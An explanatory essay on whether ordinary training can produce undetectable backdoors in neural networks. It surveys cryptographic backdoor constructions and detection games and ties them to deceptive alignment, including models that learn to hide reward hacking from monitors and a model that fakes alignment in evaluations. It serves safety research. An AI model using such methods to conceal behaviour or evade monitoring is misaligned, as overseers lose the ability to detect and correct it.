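# Can ordinary training produce cryptographically hidden mechanisms in neural networks?

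## What would it mean for a network to hide something nobody put there?

A cryptographically hidden mechanism in a neural network is behaviour encoded in the network's weights that no feasible inspection of those weights will reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for certain kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can hand over a model that passes every feasible test but still lets the holder of a secret key change its answers at will. Nobody has shown whether ordinary training, with no dishonest party involved, can produce anything comparable. The question matters to people who work on AI safety because some of their plans depend on finding bad behaviour inside a trained model before it does any harm.

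### Networks and training

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or numbers that stand for words, into another through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The adjustable constants in that chain are called weights, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. Once the weights are fixed, so is the output for every possible input. Someone who has the weights therefore has the whole function, but may not know everything about what it does, roughly as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing who wins under perfect play.

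Training starts from random weights and searches for better ones. It uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on a body of data are from the desired outputs. Gradient descent computes which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats.

A network with one weight illustrates the procedure. Suppose the output is w times the input, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. With w = 1, the output is 2, so the error is 4 and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. A few more steps bring w close to 3. Real training does the same with all the weights at once, on small random batches of data.

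In its basic form, the loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training data. Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs on that data but different outputs on other inputs, and no one specifies which of these settings gradient descent reaches. That leaves room for training to hide something, if it ever does.

### Hidden from whom?

Nothing about a finite network is hidden from someone with unlimited time, who could run it on every possible input. A network can therefore hide something only from someone with limited computing power, which cryptographers measure in computing steps. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size n of its input, such as n² or n³. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while trying every setting of an n-digit combination lock takes up to 10ⁿ. When n is 100,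 the multiplication takes about 10,000 steps and the lock takes up to 10¹⁰⁰.

Polynomial time is a slightly awkward stand-in for "feasible", because an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless. The definition also describes how running time grows with n, so strictly it doesn't apply to a single network of fixed size. For any such network, a trivial efficient program outputs the secret because the secret is already written into it, though nobody may know which program that is. Claims of hardness are therefore about families of networks of growing size, drawn at random, and they mean that any one efficient algorithm succeeds on only a vanishing share of the draws. Training already provides the random draw, because it starts from random weights.

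The same care goes into saying that two things "look the same". Suppose a judge receives the complete weights of a network and must decide whether they came from an honest training run or from one that somebody tampered with. The judge is an efficient algorithm A that answers 1 for "tampered" and 0 for "honest". If A answers 1 on 70% of the tampered networks and on 60% of the honest ones, its advantage is 0.1. In the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use, two distributions P and Q are computationally indistinguishable when, for every efficient A, the advantage

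|Pr[A(P) = 1] − Pr[A(Q) = 1]|

is negligible. Negligible means that as n grows it eventually drops below 1/n, below 1/n², and below one over any other polynomial. There is a reason for asking so much. A judge with a small but non-negligible edge could call for many samples, tally the verdicts and become nearly certain. An undetectable backdoor is planted behaviour that meets this standard.

Nobody can currently prove outright that no efficient judge exists. Cryptographers instead start from a hardness assumption, and the standard example is factoring. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 takes a moment with a pencil, but recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer. With primes of several hundred digits, a laptop can still do the multiplication at once, but no known method for ordinary computers recovers the primes in any reasonable time. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm exists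 for this, and decades of failed attempts by people with every reason to succeed support that assumption. They can then prove that a scheme is secure if the assumption holds, by showing that anyone who broke the scheme could factor large numbers with a little extra work.

A large quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, as the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson acknowledges in a 2025 talk where one of his examples relies on factoring being hard (Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*). Several of the known backdoors rely instead on the difficulty of finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids of points, a problem for which nobody knows of an efficient algorithm, even a quantum one.

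A randomly chosen instance of a hard problem can be easy. For example, more than three quarters of all whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so they are easy to start factoring. A cryptographer gets a reliably hard number by choosing two large primes and multiplying them. The cryptographer then also has a key, a short piece of information (here, one of the primes) that makes the hidden thing easy to find. When a network is trained without an attacker, nobody chooses a hard instance or holds a key.

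### A spreadsheet, a serial number and a lock

People call neural networks black boxes, and the phrase runs together situations that have little to do with one another.

An office may rely on an old payroll spreadsheet with forty linked sheets, whose author retired years ago. Nobody there can explain why the overtime column comes out right, but a patient accountant could work it out in a month. People do not yet understand the spreadsheet, and the same is certainly true of today's networks. Paul Christiano returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that tries to explain mathematically how networks behave. His *Returning to ARC* gives the example of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model that solves randomly generated mathematics problems at a high rate. No one can derive that rate by analysing how the model works, so people can only measure it by running the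 model and counting its correct answers. Christiano still thinks it very likely that an explanation exists in principle.

Suppose a refrigerator's serial number happens to be the product of two 300-digit primes. The digits completely determine the factors, but nobody can produce the factors from them, and the factors have no effect on how well the refrigerator cools. Similarly, a network has hidden structure if it has a property that no efficient algorithm can exhibit, even given all the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies hidden structure in a class of honestly trained networks. These networks have pairs of distinct inputs with almost identical outputs, but under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can find such a pair.

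Structure that nobody can find in a network may still affect its output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this possibility with tests for prime numbers. Fermat's test of a number n raises a smaller number a to the power n, divides the result by n and keeps the remainder. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 is not prime. The remainder differs from 2 because 15 has smaller factors, but the calculation never finds 3 or 5. The test is still fast for a six-hundred-digit number, even when nobody can find its factors.

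An electronic door lock can use this. Suppose its program contains only a scrambled version of the master code, from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. When someone types a code, the program scrambles it in the same way and opens the door if the result matches the stored version. A locksmith can read every line of the program and still not find a code that opens the door. The equivalent in a network would be a hidden mechanism, which is hidden structure that also determines what the network does on inputs it could receive. The input that activates the mechanism is called the trigger.

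The locksmith can see that a master code exists, but a better hidden mechanism would conceal even that. Aaronson imagines a benign example in which developers train a shutdown phrase into a model and disguise it so well that even the model would need an astronomical amount of time to find it by examining its own weights.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes static detection, which judges a network from its weights alone, from dynamic detection, which judges whether a given input is a trigger. Dynamic detection can succeed in some cases where static detection is infeasible. Similarly, a guard watching a keypad may notice a master code when someone uses it, even if reading the keypad's program would not have revealed it.

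A better tool or more patience would be enough to make sense of the spreadsheet, but the serial number and the lock would require either the key or a method that overturns a hardness assumption. So the fact that we don't understand networks today is weak evidence that they hide anything in the cryptographic sense. ARC remarks that most trained networks remain largely obfuscated to the people who study them, and treats this as a reason to take obfuscation seriously in practice. That seems fair as a warning. But the evidence that factoring is hard comes from long efforts to solve one clearly stated problem, and "explain this network" has never been stated that clearly.

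### Without an adversary

In the known constructions, someone deliberately hides the behaviour. "Ordinary training" involves no such person, but the term can still mean several things, depending on whether anything else favours concealment.

In the simplest case, nothing in training pushes the network to hide anything. The developer trains it to predict the next word or label photographs by lowering a loss on data, and nobody looks for bad behaviour or trains against it. A hidden mechanism would have to be a by-product, which either helped to lower the loss or came along with something that did. ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce an object as precise as the one in its own theoretical backdoor. It finds a more informal kind of obfuscation much more plausible.

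Most developers of large models look for behaviour they dislike and train against what they find. Suppose a monitor flags cheating on programming tasks and every flag raises the loss. The loss falls just as far if the model cheats in ways the monitor misses as it does if the model cheats less, so the procedure rewards concealment even though nobody intended it to. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that penalties of this sort may produce models that still chase reward but try harder to avoid being caught, and that evidence from the last few years has made this look more likely. But once the cheating gets past the monitor in use, hiding it better doesn't reduce the penalty further, and getting past one monitor is a much weaker condition than getting past every efficient algorithm.

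The trained model itself might also try to hide something. Christiano describes a system with ambitious real-world aims that wants to be deployed as widely as possible and would do whatever it took to look aligned (as though it shared its developers' intentions) in every evaluation. In this case there is an adversary, which arose during training.

The answer may well differ between these cases. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, discusses a related problem, whether language models could hide messages in ordinary-looking text with cryptographic strength. It doubts that a network could learn the very deep circuits that the usual methods need, and that gradient descent would favour such circuits even if they were learnable. Penalties change what gradient descent favours, but they don't make a circuit learnable.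 So even if plain training never favours hidden mechanisms, penalised training might still produce them. A proof that gradient descent cannot reach them at all would rule them out in both cases, and a model trying to hide something would then need another way to influence its own weights.

Suppose nobody designed the architecture, data or training procedure to hide anything. The open question is whether gradient descent from random initial weights can then produce, with more than negligible probability, a network whose behaviour on inputs it could receive depends on a property that no efficient algorithm can find from the weights. Much of the interest comes from deceptive alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced this term for a model that behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so will let it pursue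 other aims later. As ARC points out, such a model resembles one with a backdoor, because it behaves well on ordinary inputs but not on a trigger, in this case a clue that training is over. Nobody needs to hold a key, because deployment itself may supply the clue. If ordinary training can produce hidden mechanisms, a developer might have every weight of a deceptively aligned model and no feasible way to tell it from a sound one. If it cannot, deceptive alignment could still happen and be hard to detect, but better tools might overcome the difficulty.

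## What does the attacker contribute in the known constructions?

Goldwasser and colleagues define what a dishonest trainer needs, using the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The firm runs one algorithm to produce the network and a secret key. Later it runs another, which takes an applicant's file and the key and returns a nearly identical file that gets the opposite answer. The firm could then sell approvals by telling customers to change the last few digits of the amount they ask for. Cryptographers know several ways to build such a network, and in each the firm does something that an honest trainer would have no reason to do. Training could produce a hidden mechanism without an attacker only by including the same step or reaching the same result another way.

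### A signature check beside the classifier

The simplest construction uses digital signatures, which let a phone check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. The manufacturer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the signing key, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages.

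The dishonest firm takes any classifier and adds a signature check that runs alongside it. The network treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the answer the message specifies. Otherwise, it outputs the original classifier's answer. The signature takes up only a small part of the input, so the altered input stays close to the original.

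An ordinary file is extremely unlikely to contain a valid signature, so the network passes every test of accuracy. If the bank can only send in files and look at the answers, it cannot distinguish this network from the original. If it has all the weights, the bank can see from them that the network contains a signature check, but it still cannot find a file on which the two networks disagree, because that would require forging a signature.

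To produce this backdoor without an attacker, training would have to build a working signature verifier. The loss seems to be a bigger obstacle than the network's size or depth. Goldwasser and colleagues show that four layers are enough for one signature scheme, if some units compute a sine. But on any input without a valid signature, the verifier outputs "no", and in most natural versions a slight change to its weights doesn't alter that output. The slope of the loss with respect to those weights is then zero, so gradient descent does not change them. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a problem for the bank, which might have hoped to remove a backdoor with extra training.

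The same flatness counts against a verifier forming by itself. A half-finished verifier that rejects all the training data has the same loss as a finished one, so the loss provides no gradient toward finishing it. A finished verifier would also have no effect without signed inputs, which the dishonest firm supplies. Without the firm, there may be no one who has the signing key needed to make them.

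### Tampering with the random numbers

The signature check stands out because honest training wouldn't have put one there. Another construction in the same paper leaves no such sign. The firm runs exactly the training algorithm the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the initial weights.

It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has a list of random weights g and a random offset b. Given an input x, the unit multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of x, adds up the products to get a number written g·x, and outputs

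cos(2π(g·x + b)).

The weights in g never change after the initial draw. Training adjusts only the final layer, which multiplies each unit's output by a weight and adds up the results. The network answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative.

An honest trainer draws every entry of g from a bell curve. A dishonest trainer first picks a secret list of numbers, s, as the key, then draws each g so that g·s falls very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5. To change the network's answer on an input, the trainer adds s to the input. This shifts the angle inside each unit by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the sign of the cosine.

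Suppose there are only two units, and for some applicant the values of g·x + b are 0.1 and 0.3. The cosines are 0.81 and −0.31. If both final weights are 1, the total is 0.50 and the answer is yes. Suppose also that g·s is 3.5 for the first unit and −1.5 for the second. Adding the key turns 0.1 into 3.6 and 0.3 into −1.2, so the cosines become −0.81 and 0.31, the total becomes −0.50 and the answer becomes no. Every term changes sign, so this works whatever final weights training produces, as long as the total isn't too close to zero. The firm can therefore do the rest of the training honestly.

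The bank can see every g, but that doesn't help it. Plotted as points in a high-dimensional space, the lists form a round cloud from almost any angle. The cloud separates into thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes, only along the direction of s. Telling such a layered cloud from a smooth one is closely related to a problem called continuous learning with errors. A 2021 proof showed that an efficient solution to that problem would give an efficient quantum method for finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and nobody knows of such a method.

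The paper also sketches a version for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is yes if the average over its units exceeds a threshold. The dishonest trainer draws weights that vary slightly more along a secret direction, which involves only a few entries of the input. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the units' weighted sums. Because negative sums become zero, the wider spread raises the average above the threshold, so the trainer can change a no to a yes but not a yes to a no.

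Finding the secret direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), and the evidence that it is hard comes from a puzzle about graphs. In the puzzle, a coin flip decides whether each pair among n people know each other. Someone then secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to one another. If the group is much smaller than √n, nobody knows an efficient way to detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2026 paper that extends the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers that have already been trained, so the idea isn't limited to toy networks, but someone still has to plant the direction.

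In both versions, the attacker can easily choose s first and then draw weights to fit it, but finding s from the weights is infeasible. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in their construction, too, drawing the key and the weights together gives a far better key than any efficient search could find afterwards. Multiplying two large primes is similarly easy, while recovering them from the product is believed to be hard.

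An honest draw of the weights has no s behind it. Could a network get one by luck? Take any particular s and a network with 1,000 units. The chance that g·s falls within 0.01 of a half-integer is about 2% for each unit, so the chance that it does so for all of them is about 1 in 10¹⁶⁹⁹. There are many possible choices of s, but at the sizes the construction uses there are nowhere near enough to make up for odds like that. So the tampered networks really do differ from honest ones, and someone with unlimited time could tell them apart. Ordinary training, which starts from honest random numbers, almost certainly starts without a hidden direction of this kind. (The structure that Bogdanov and colleagues found in 2026 is different, because honest random weights already contain it.)

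Training would also have to preserve the direction after producing it. In the random Fourier features method the first layer stays frozen, but in most real networks gradient descent adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The construction only works if the weights fall into extremely thin layers along the direction, and ordinary updates would probably blur these layers unless something prevented it.

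### A key that gives its owner nothing

Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the later observation that outsiders can efficiently do better without the key to the random Fourier features backdoor than its owner can do with it. They describe this in terms of a backdoor's strength, which compares what the owner can achieve with the best that any efficient outsider can achieve. A strength above 1 means that the key gives the owner an advantage, but the strength of this backdoor is below 1.

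A plausible reason is that these networks are already very sensitive to small changes in the input. A unit's cosine goes through a full cycle whenever g·x changes by 1, and a step of length 1 in a random direction typically changes g·x by about that much. One such step, which is shorter than the attacker's key, therefore scrambles all the units at once, and a few attempts should be enough to flip the answer.

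The undetectability theorem still holds, so no efficient test can separate tampered networks from honest ones. The outsiders' method must therefore work about equally well on both, since otherwise trying it would be such a test. This means the honest networks were already about as fragile as the tampered ones. The tampered networks do contain a hidden structure, the direction s, but anyone can produce the behaviour that s was supposed to control.

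A similar doubt applies to the ReLU version. Adding any vector to an input usually makes the input longer, which also spreads out the units' sums and raises their average output. An outsider without the key should therefore get much the same effect by making a somewhat larger change.

Someone might one day show that ordinary training produces networks containing a direction that nobody can find. To show that this direction is a dangerous hidden mechanism, they would also have to show that it does something people couldn't easily produce, or notice, by other means.

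### A game where the defender sees the trigger

So far the bank has relied on static detection. It might do better with dynamic detection, judging each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies dynamic detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions is allowed.

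1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender gets the full description of the function and must say which case it is.

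A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class of functions is efficiently defendable if some efficient defender wins almost always when ε is small enough.

The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger, x*, because otherwise the game would be hopeless for the defender. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose the f that answers 1 on x*, and then an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one special input, along with an unrelated input on which it answers 0. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because the attacker would have removed an existing backdoor instead of adding one.

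With the rule in place, a defender with unlimited time can win almost always if ε is small enough, and the more varied the class is, the smaller ε has to be. An efficient defender can do the same for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But an efficient defender can do almost no better than guess when the class contains all polynomial-size circuits (roughly, all programs of reasonable length). This last result, Theorem 5.2 of the paper, assumes that two cryptographic tools exist.

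One of these tools is a pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute with its key but whose outputs look random to anyone without it. The defender receives the whole program, so they could read a key written into it. The attacker therefore also needs obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but hides how. The theorem uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them was obfuscated.

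The attacker picks a random key K, and the honest function f is the obfuscated program for the pseudorandom function with that key. After receiving the trigger x*, the attacker builds a function f* that gives the opposite answer on x* and agrees with f everywhere else. If inputs are 128 bits long, the two functions disagree on one input out of about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Obfuscation alone doesn't make f and f* look alike, because they compute different functions. The proof also needs a punctured key, a modified version of K that still computes the function everywhere except at x* and gives no usable information about the missing answer. The proof then introduces an intermediate program that contains the punctured key and, separately, the correct answer for x*. This program computes the same function as f, so nobody can efficiently tell the two apart after obfuscation. It differs from f* only in the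 stored answer for x*, which is wrong in f*. But the correct answer looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key, so they can't tell these two programs apart either. Therefore, f* with its trigger looks just like f with a random input.

The defender therefore fails even when given the trigger, like a guard who watches someone type the master code into the door lock and sees nothing unusual. None of the constructions in Goldwasser and colleagues has this guarantee.

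The attacker contributes a great deal in this game, though. The honest function is itself an obfuscated program that produces noise, and nobody trains a network to compute such a function. The trigger also stays hidden only if K stays secret. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger by computing the correct answer for x* and comparing it with the function's output.

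### Honest networks that are already obfuscated

An attacker who hides a signature check by obfuscating the whole network may still not have an undetectable backdoor. To be undetectable, a backdoored network must be hard to distinguish from one that came straight out of training, and an obfuscated network may look nothing like that. Goldwasser and colleagues note that indistinguishability obfuscation isn't strong enough to solve this problem.

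*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by assuming that even an honest firm obfuscates its network before release, to protect its trade secrets and training data. The honest firm can train the network by any method it likes. A dishonest firm adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation step. The backdoor is undetectable even to someone with all the weights, and a customer who has seen some inputs that trigger it still can't make new ones.

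The backdoor works only for someone who knows a secret seed. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed, of 128 bits for example, into a 256-bit number that looks random. The backdoored network contains such a number and checks whether part of the input is a seed that produces it. If the number were truly random, there would almost certainly be no such seed, since there are only 2¹²⁸ seeds for 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. The check would then never succeed, and the network would compute the same function as a clean one. Without the seed, nobody can efficiently tell the two kinds of number apart, so nobody can efficiently tell whether the check can ever succeed.

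Kalavasis and colleagues explain why an ordinary hard puzzle could not replace the generator. Suppose a network contained a large logic puzzle, and any solution to it opened the backdoor. Deciding whether such puzzles have solutions is hard in general, but that only means no efficient algorithm handles all of them. A tester who had the solution to this particular puzzle would find the backdoor immediately. As with factoring, secrecy requires a way to draw cases that are reliably hard. A complicated logical condition that ended up in a network's weights would not automatically meet that standard.

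Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest networks in this construction are contrived, and that the obfuscation is far too inefficient to use in practice. Both points seem right, and they make the result a poor model of how companies release networks today. But blending in matters less for ordinary training than for an attacker, because any network that ordinary training produces is honestly trained by definition. Training would still need some process that makes the mechanism infeasible to find, and the only such process in this construction is an algorithm that cryptographers designed for the purpose.

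### Who could supply the ingredients?

The constructions draw on four ingredients, but no construction needs the attacker to supply all four in full. For example, the random Fourier features backdoor uses no obfuscator because its weights already look like random numbers.

| Ingredient | What the attacker does | What could supply it without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A key | Chooses a secret signing key, direction or seed and uses it to make triggers | The random initial weights or the data might fix such a value, but nobody would hold it. Triggers would have to arrive by themselves, for example as signs that the model is now in use. |
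| Joint sampling of key and weights | Chooses the key first, then draws weights to fit it | Luck almost never produces the hidden direction. Gradient descent might build something similar if each partial step lowered the loss. Structure that random weights already contain would not need this step. |
| An obfuscator | Runs a purpose-built algorithm on the finished program | No known part of ordinary training does this. Training does produce networks that people find hard to read, but with no proof that reading them is infeasible. |
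| A reason to hide | Wants to use the backdoor without the bank noticing | Plain training has none. Penalties for behaviour that a monitor catches could provide one, and so could a model with aims of its own. |

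## Do honestly trained networks already contain structure that nobody can find?

At least one class of honestly trained networks already contains structure that nobody can find, if a standard assumption about lattices holds. Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) designed a backdoor, and their proof that it is hard to detect also implies that networks without the backdoor almost always contain the same hidden structure. This structure is a collision, a pair of different inputs that the network maps to unusually close outputs. The MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) describe collisions as a kind of dual to adversarial examples, which are nearby inputs with different outputs.

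### How two inputs collide

Suppose one unit in a network's first layer takes four pixels as input, with weights 1.2, 0.7, −0.4 and 1.52. On an image with pixel values 100, 120, 90 and 80, its weighted sum is 289.6. Raising the first three pixels by 1 and lowering the fourth by 1 changes the sum by only 1.2 + 0.7 − 0.4 − 1.52 = −0.02, while raising all four by 1 changes it by 3.02. These changes are the same for any image because they depend only on the weights and the signs of the pixel changes.

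With four pixels there are 16 patterns to try, and with 100 pixels there are about 10³⁰. A real first layer also has many units, and the same pattern must nearly cancel in all of them. Let A be the table of first-layer weights, with a row for each of the m units and a column for each of the n pixels. The layer turns an image x into the list of sums Ax. Adding a pattern z of +1s and −1s to the image changes Ax by Az. If every entry of Az is tiny, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x.

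A change of one grey level per pixel is hard to see, but the pattern z can be scaled up. Adding 50z changes every pixel by 50 levels but changes the sums by only 50 times a tiny amount.

### The three conditions

The result covers networks that meet three conditions. The first concerns A, whose entries must be drawn independently from a bell curve (a Gaussian) and stay frozen throughout training. The layer must also compress its input by having fewer units than there are pixels. Frozen random layers are a known technique, though most modern networks train their first layer along with the rest.

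The later layers must roughly preserve distances, meaning that for some constants a and b, the distance between two outputs lies between a and b times the distance between the lists of sums that went in. The upper limit ensures that a collision in the first layer remains a collision at the output, while the lower limit prevents the later layers from adding easy-to-find collisions, since any collision at the output must come from the first layer. This excludes ordinary classifiers, because a final layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores creates new collisions. Within these limits, the trainer can train the later layers by any efficient method.

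Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. If fractions were allowed, anyone could find a collision with school algebra, because Az = 0 is a set of m equations in more than m unknowns. Rounding the solution to whole numbers means that Az is no longer zero. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method of solving and then rounding, and finds that the rounded solutions are far from the best ones that exist.

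### From backdoored networks to honest ones

A dishonest trainer plants the backdoor by choosing z at random, then drawing the rows of A from the bell curve and keeping only those whose weighted sum with z is close to zero. The trainer does the rest of the training honestly, keeps z as the key, and can add it to any image to get a collision.

The distribution of these matrices differs slightly from that of honest ones. A matrix with twice as many collisions is twice as likely to come out of this procedure, because the trainer could have started from any of its collisions. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of collisions varies very little from one matrix to another, so this weighting makes little difference. If a few matrices instead had a huge number of collisions and most had none, the planted matrices would all come from those few.

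Total variation distance measures the difference between the two kinds of network. It is the largest advantage any judge could have in telling them apart, even with all the weights and unlimited time. This distance shrinks towards zero as the networks grow, provided m becomes an ever smaller fraction of n.

The judge's advantage shrinks slowly, though, at roughly the rate of √(m/n), so it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. An efficient judge can achieve about this much by summing the squares of all the first-layer weights, because planted rows are slightly too short. By a rough calculation, the advantage is 0.09 with 10 units and 100 pixels, which would give an attacker who sold many such networks reason to worry.

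The argument about honest networks requires only that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks be small. A judge with unlimited time could try every sign pattern on a network and answer 1 if any of them gives a collision. On a backdoored network, the answer would always be 1. If 20% of honest networks had no collision, the judge would have an advantage of 0.2, which is impossible when the distance is less than 0.2. So almost every large honest network must have a collision too. A trainer who chooses the key and the weights together knows a collision, but collisions exist even without that step.

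### Counting the collisions

A direct count gives the same conclusion and shows how close these collisions are. For any fixed sign pattern z, each entry of Az is a sum of n independent bell-curve draws, some with their signs reversed, so it is also a bell-curve draw, with a typical size of √n. Let κ be a small number that sets how close to zero the entries must be. The chance that one entry is at most κ√n in size is about 0.8κ, because the standard bell curve has a height of about 0.4 at zero and the allowed interval is 2κ wide in units of √n.

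The m rows are independent, so the chance that all the entries are this small is about (0.8κ)ᵐ. Since there are 2ⁿ sign patterns, the expected number that succeed is about

2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ.

For n = 100 and m = 10, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sign patterns. The expected number of successes is about 1.3 billion at κ = 0.01 and about 0.13 at κ = 0.001, and it passes 1 at κ ≈ 0.0012. Solutions should therefore exist down to a κ of about 0.001. At κ = 0.001, a solution keeps all ten entries of Az within about 0.01 of zero, whereas a typical sign pattern gives entries with magnitudes around 10.

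A few matrices with enormous numbers of solutions could raise the expected number above 1 even if a typical matrix had none. The proof that the number varies little from matrix to matrix rules this out when m is a small enough fraction of n. In related work, *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) had already proved that solutions appear at a sharp threshold in a simple model of a neural network.

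The same kind of arithmetic ruled out a hidden direction arising by chance in the random Fourier features network, because there were too few possible directions for one to satisfy so many units. But a compressing layer takes in more pixels than it has units, so there can be more sign patterns than conditions they must meet.

### Why nobody can find them

A simple search method goes through the columns of A in order and chooses +1 or −1 for each, whichever keeps the running total shorter. In Bogdanov and colleagues' 2025 paper, a refined version of this method reaches a κ of roughly √(m/n), ignoring constant factors. For 10 units and 100 pixels that is about 0.3, while solutions exist down to about 0.001. As n/m increases, the smallest κ that exists falls exponentially, but the best κ that known efficient algorithms reach falls only as √(m/n).

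Better algorithms might exist, and random instances of a hard problem can be easy. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, deal with both possibilities by linking random matrices to the hardest cases of a lattice problem. A lattice is a grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some basic vectors. The problem is the search for short vectors on which several of the earlier backdoors also rely. Their argument shows how a program that found good sign patterns could be used to solve it:

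1. Take any lattice, however difficult, and draw many random points from a wide bell curve.
2. Record where each point falls within its cell of the grid. If the curve is wide enough, these positions are almost perfectly random whatever the lattice, and they become the columns of a matrix.
3. Run the program on this matrix to get signs that make the columns nearly cancel.
4. Combine the original points using the same signs, then subtract the small leftover from step 3. The result is a lattice vector somewhat shorter than the basic vectors.

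Repeating this gives shorter and shorter vectors. An efficient program that worked on random matrices would therefore work on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Cryptographers have studied such lattice problems for decades without finding an efficient algorithm. The argument also works when the matrix entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of following a bell curve.

This result means that an ordinary random draw of these matrices already produces a hard instance, so no attacker is needed to create one. By contrast, a cryptographer who relies on factoring must choose two large primes, because a random number won't do.

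The backdoor relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a small collision. Such a collision is a list z of integers in a limited range, not all zero, for which every entry of Az has size at most 1/m^ε, where ε is any fixed positive number. Bogdanov and colleagues base this assumption on the worst-case hardness of finding short lattice vectors.

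Theorem 7 of their paper applies the assumption to deep networks. Let d be the number of layers. The units are leaky ReLUs, which leave positive sums unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small constant α. Each later layer may stretch some directions at most γ times as much as others. The strength of the backdoor, meaning its owner's advantage over efficient outsiders, is then at least a constant times

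α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

The factor 2^(n/m) comes from compression in the first layer, and the other factors reduce the strength. For example, with 10,000 pixels, 100 first-layer units, 10 layers, α = 0.01 and γ = 1, compression contributes about 10³⁰. The leaky units reduce this by a factor of 10²⁰, and the remaining terms reduce it by about another 1,000 if ε is very small. The resulting strength is around 10⁷, ignoring the unknown constant. In an honest network of this kind, collisions about as close as the planted ones almost always exist, but no one has the key.

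The guarantee needs many more pixels than units. If a layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and the formula gives a strength below 1. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open whether their proof extends to cases where n is a fixed multiple of m. For those cases, the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues offers a different kind of evidence by showing that good solutions cannot lie at certain intermediate angles to one another. This rules out algorithms whose answers change only slightly when the matrix changes slightly, but other kinds of algorithm might still succeed.

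### What the experiments measured

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar items. Its frozen first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and they added a training penalty to keep the later layers from distorting distances. A simple classifier using these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. So a network can meet these conditions and still learn something useful, though this task is easy by current standards.

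They used the key to produce pairs of visibly different pictures with almost identical embeddings. They did not estimate the total variation distance for this network. For an honest network of this size, the count gives a smallest κ of about 0.15 among plain sign patterns, so none of those patterns would be this extreme.

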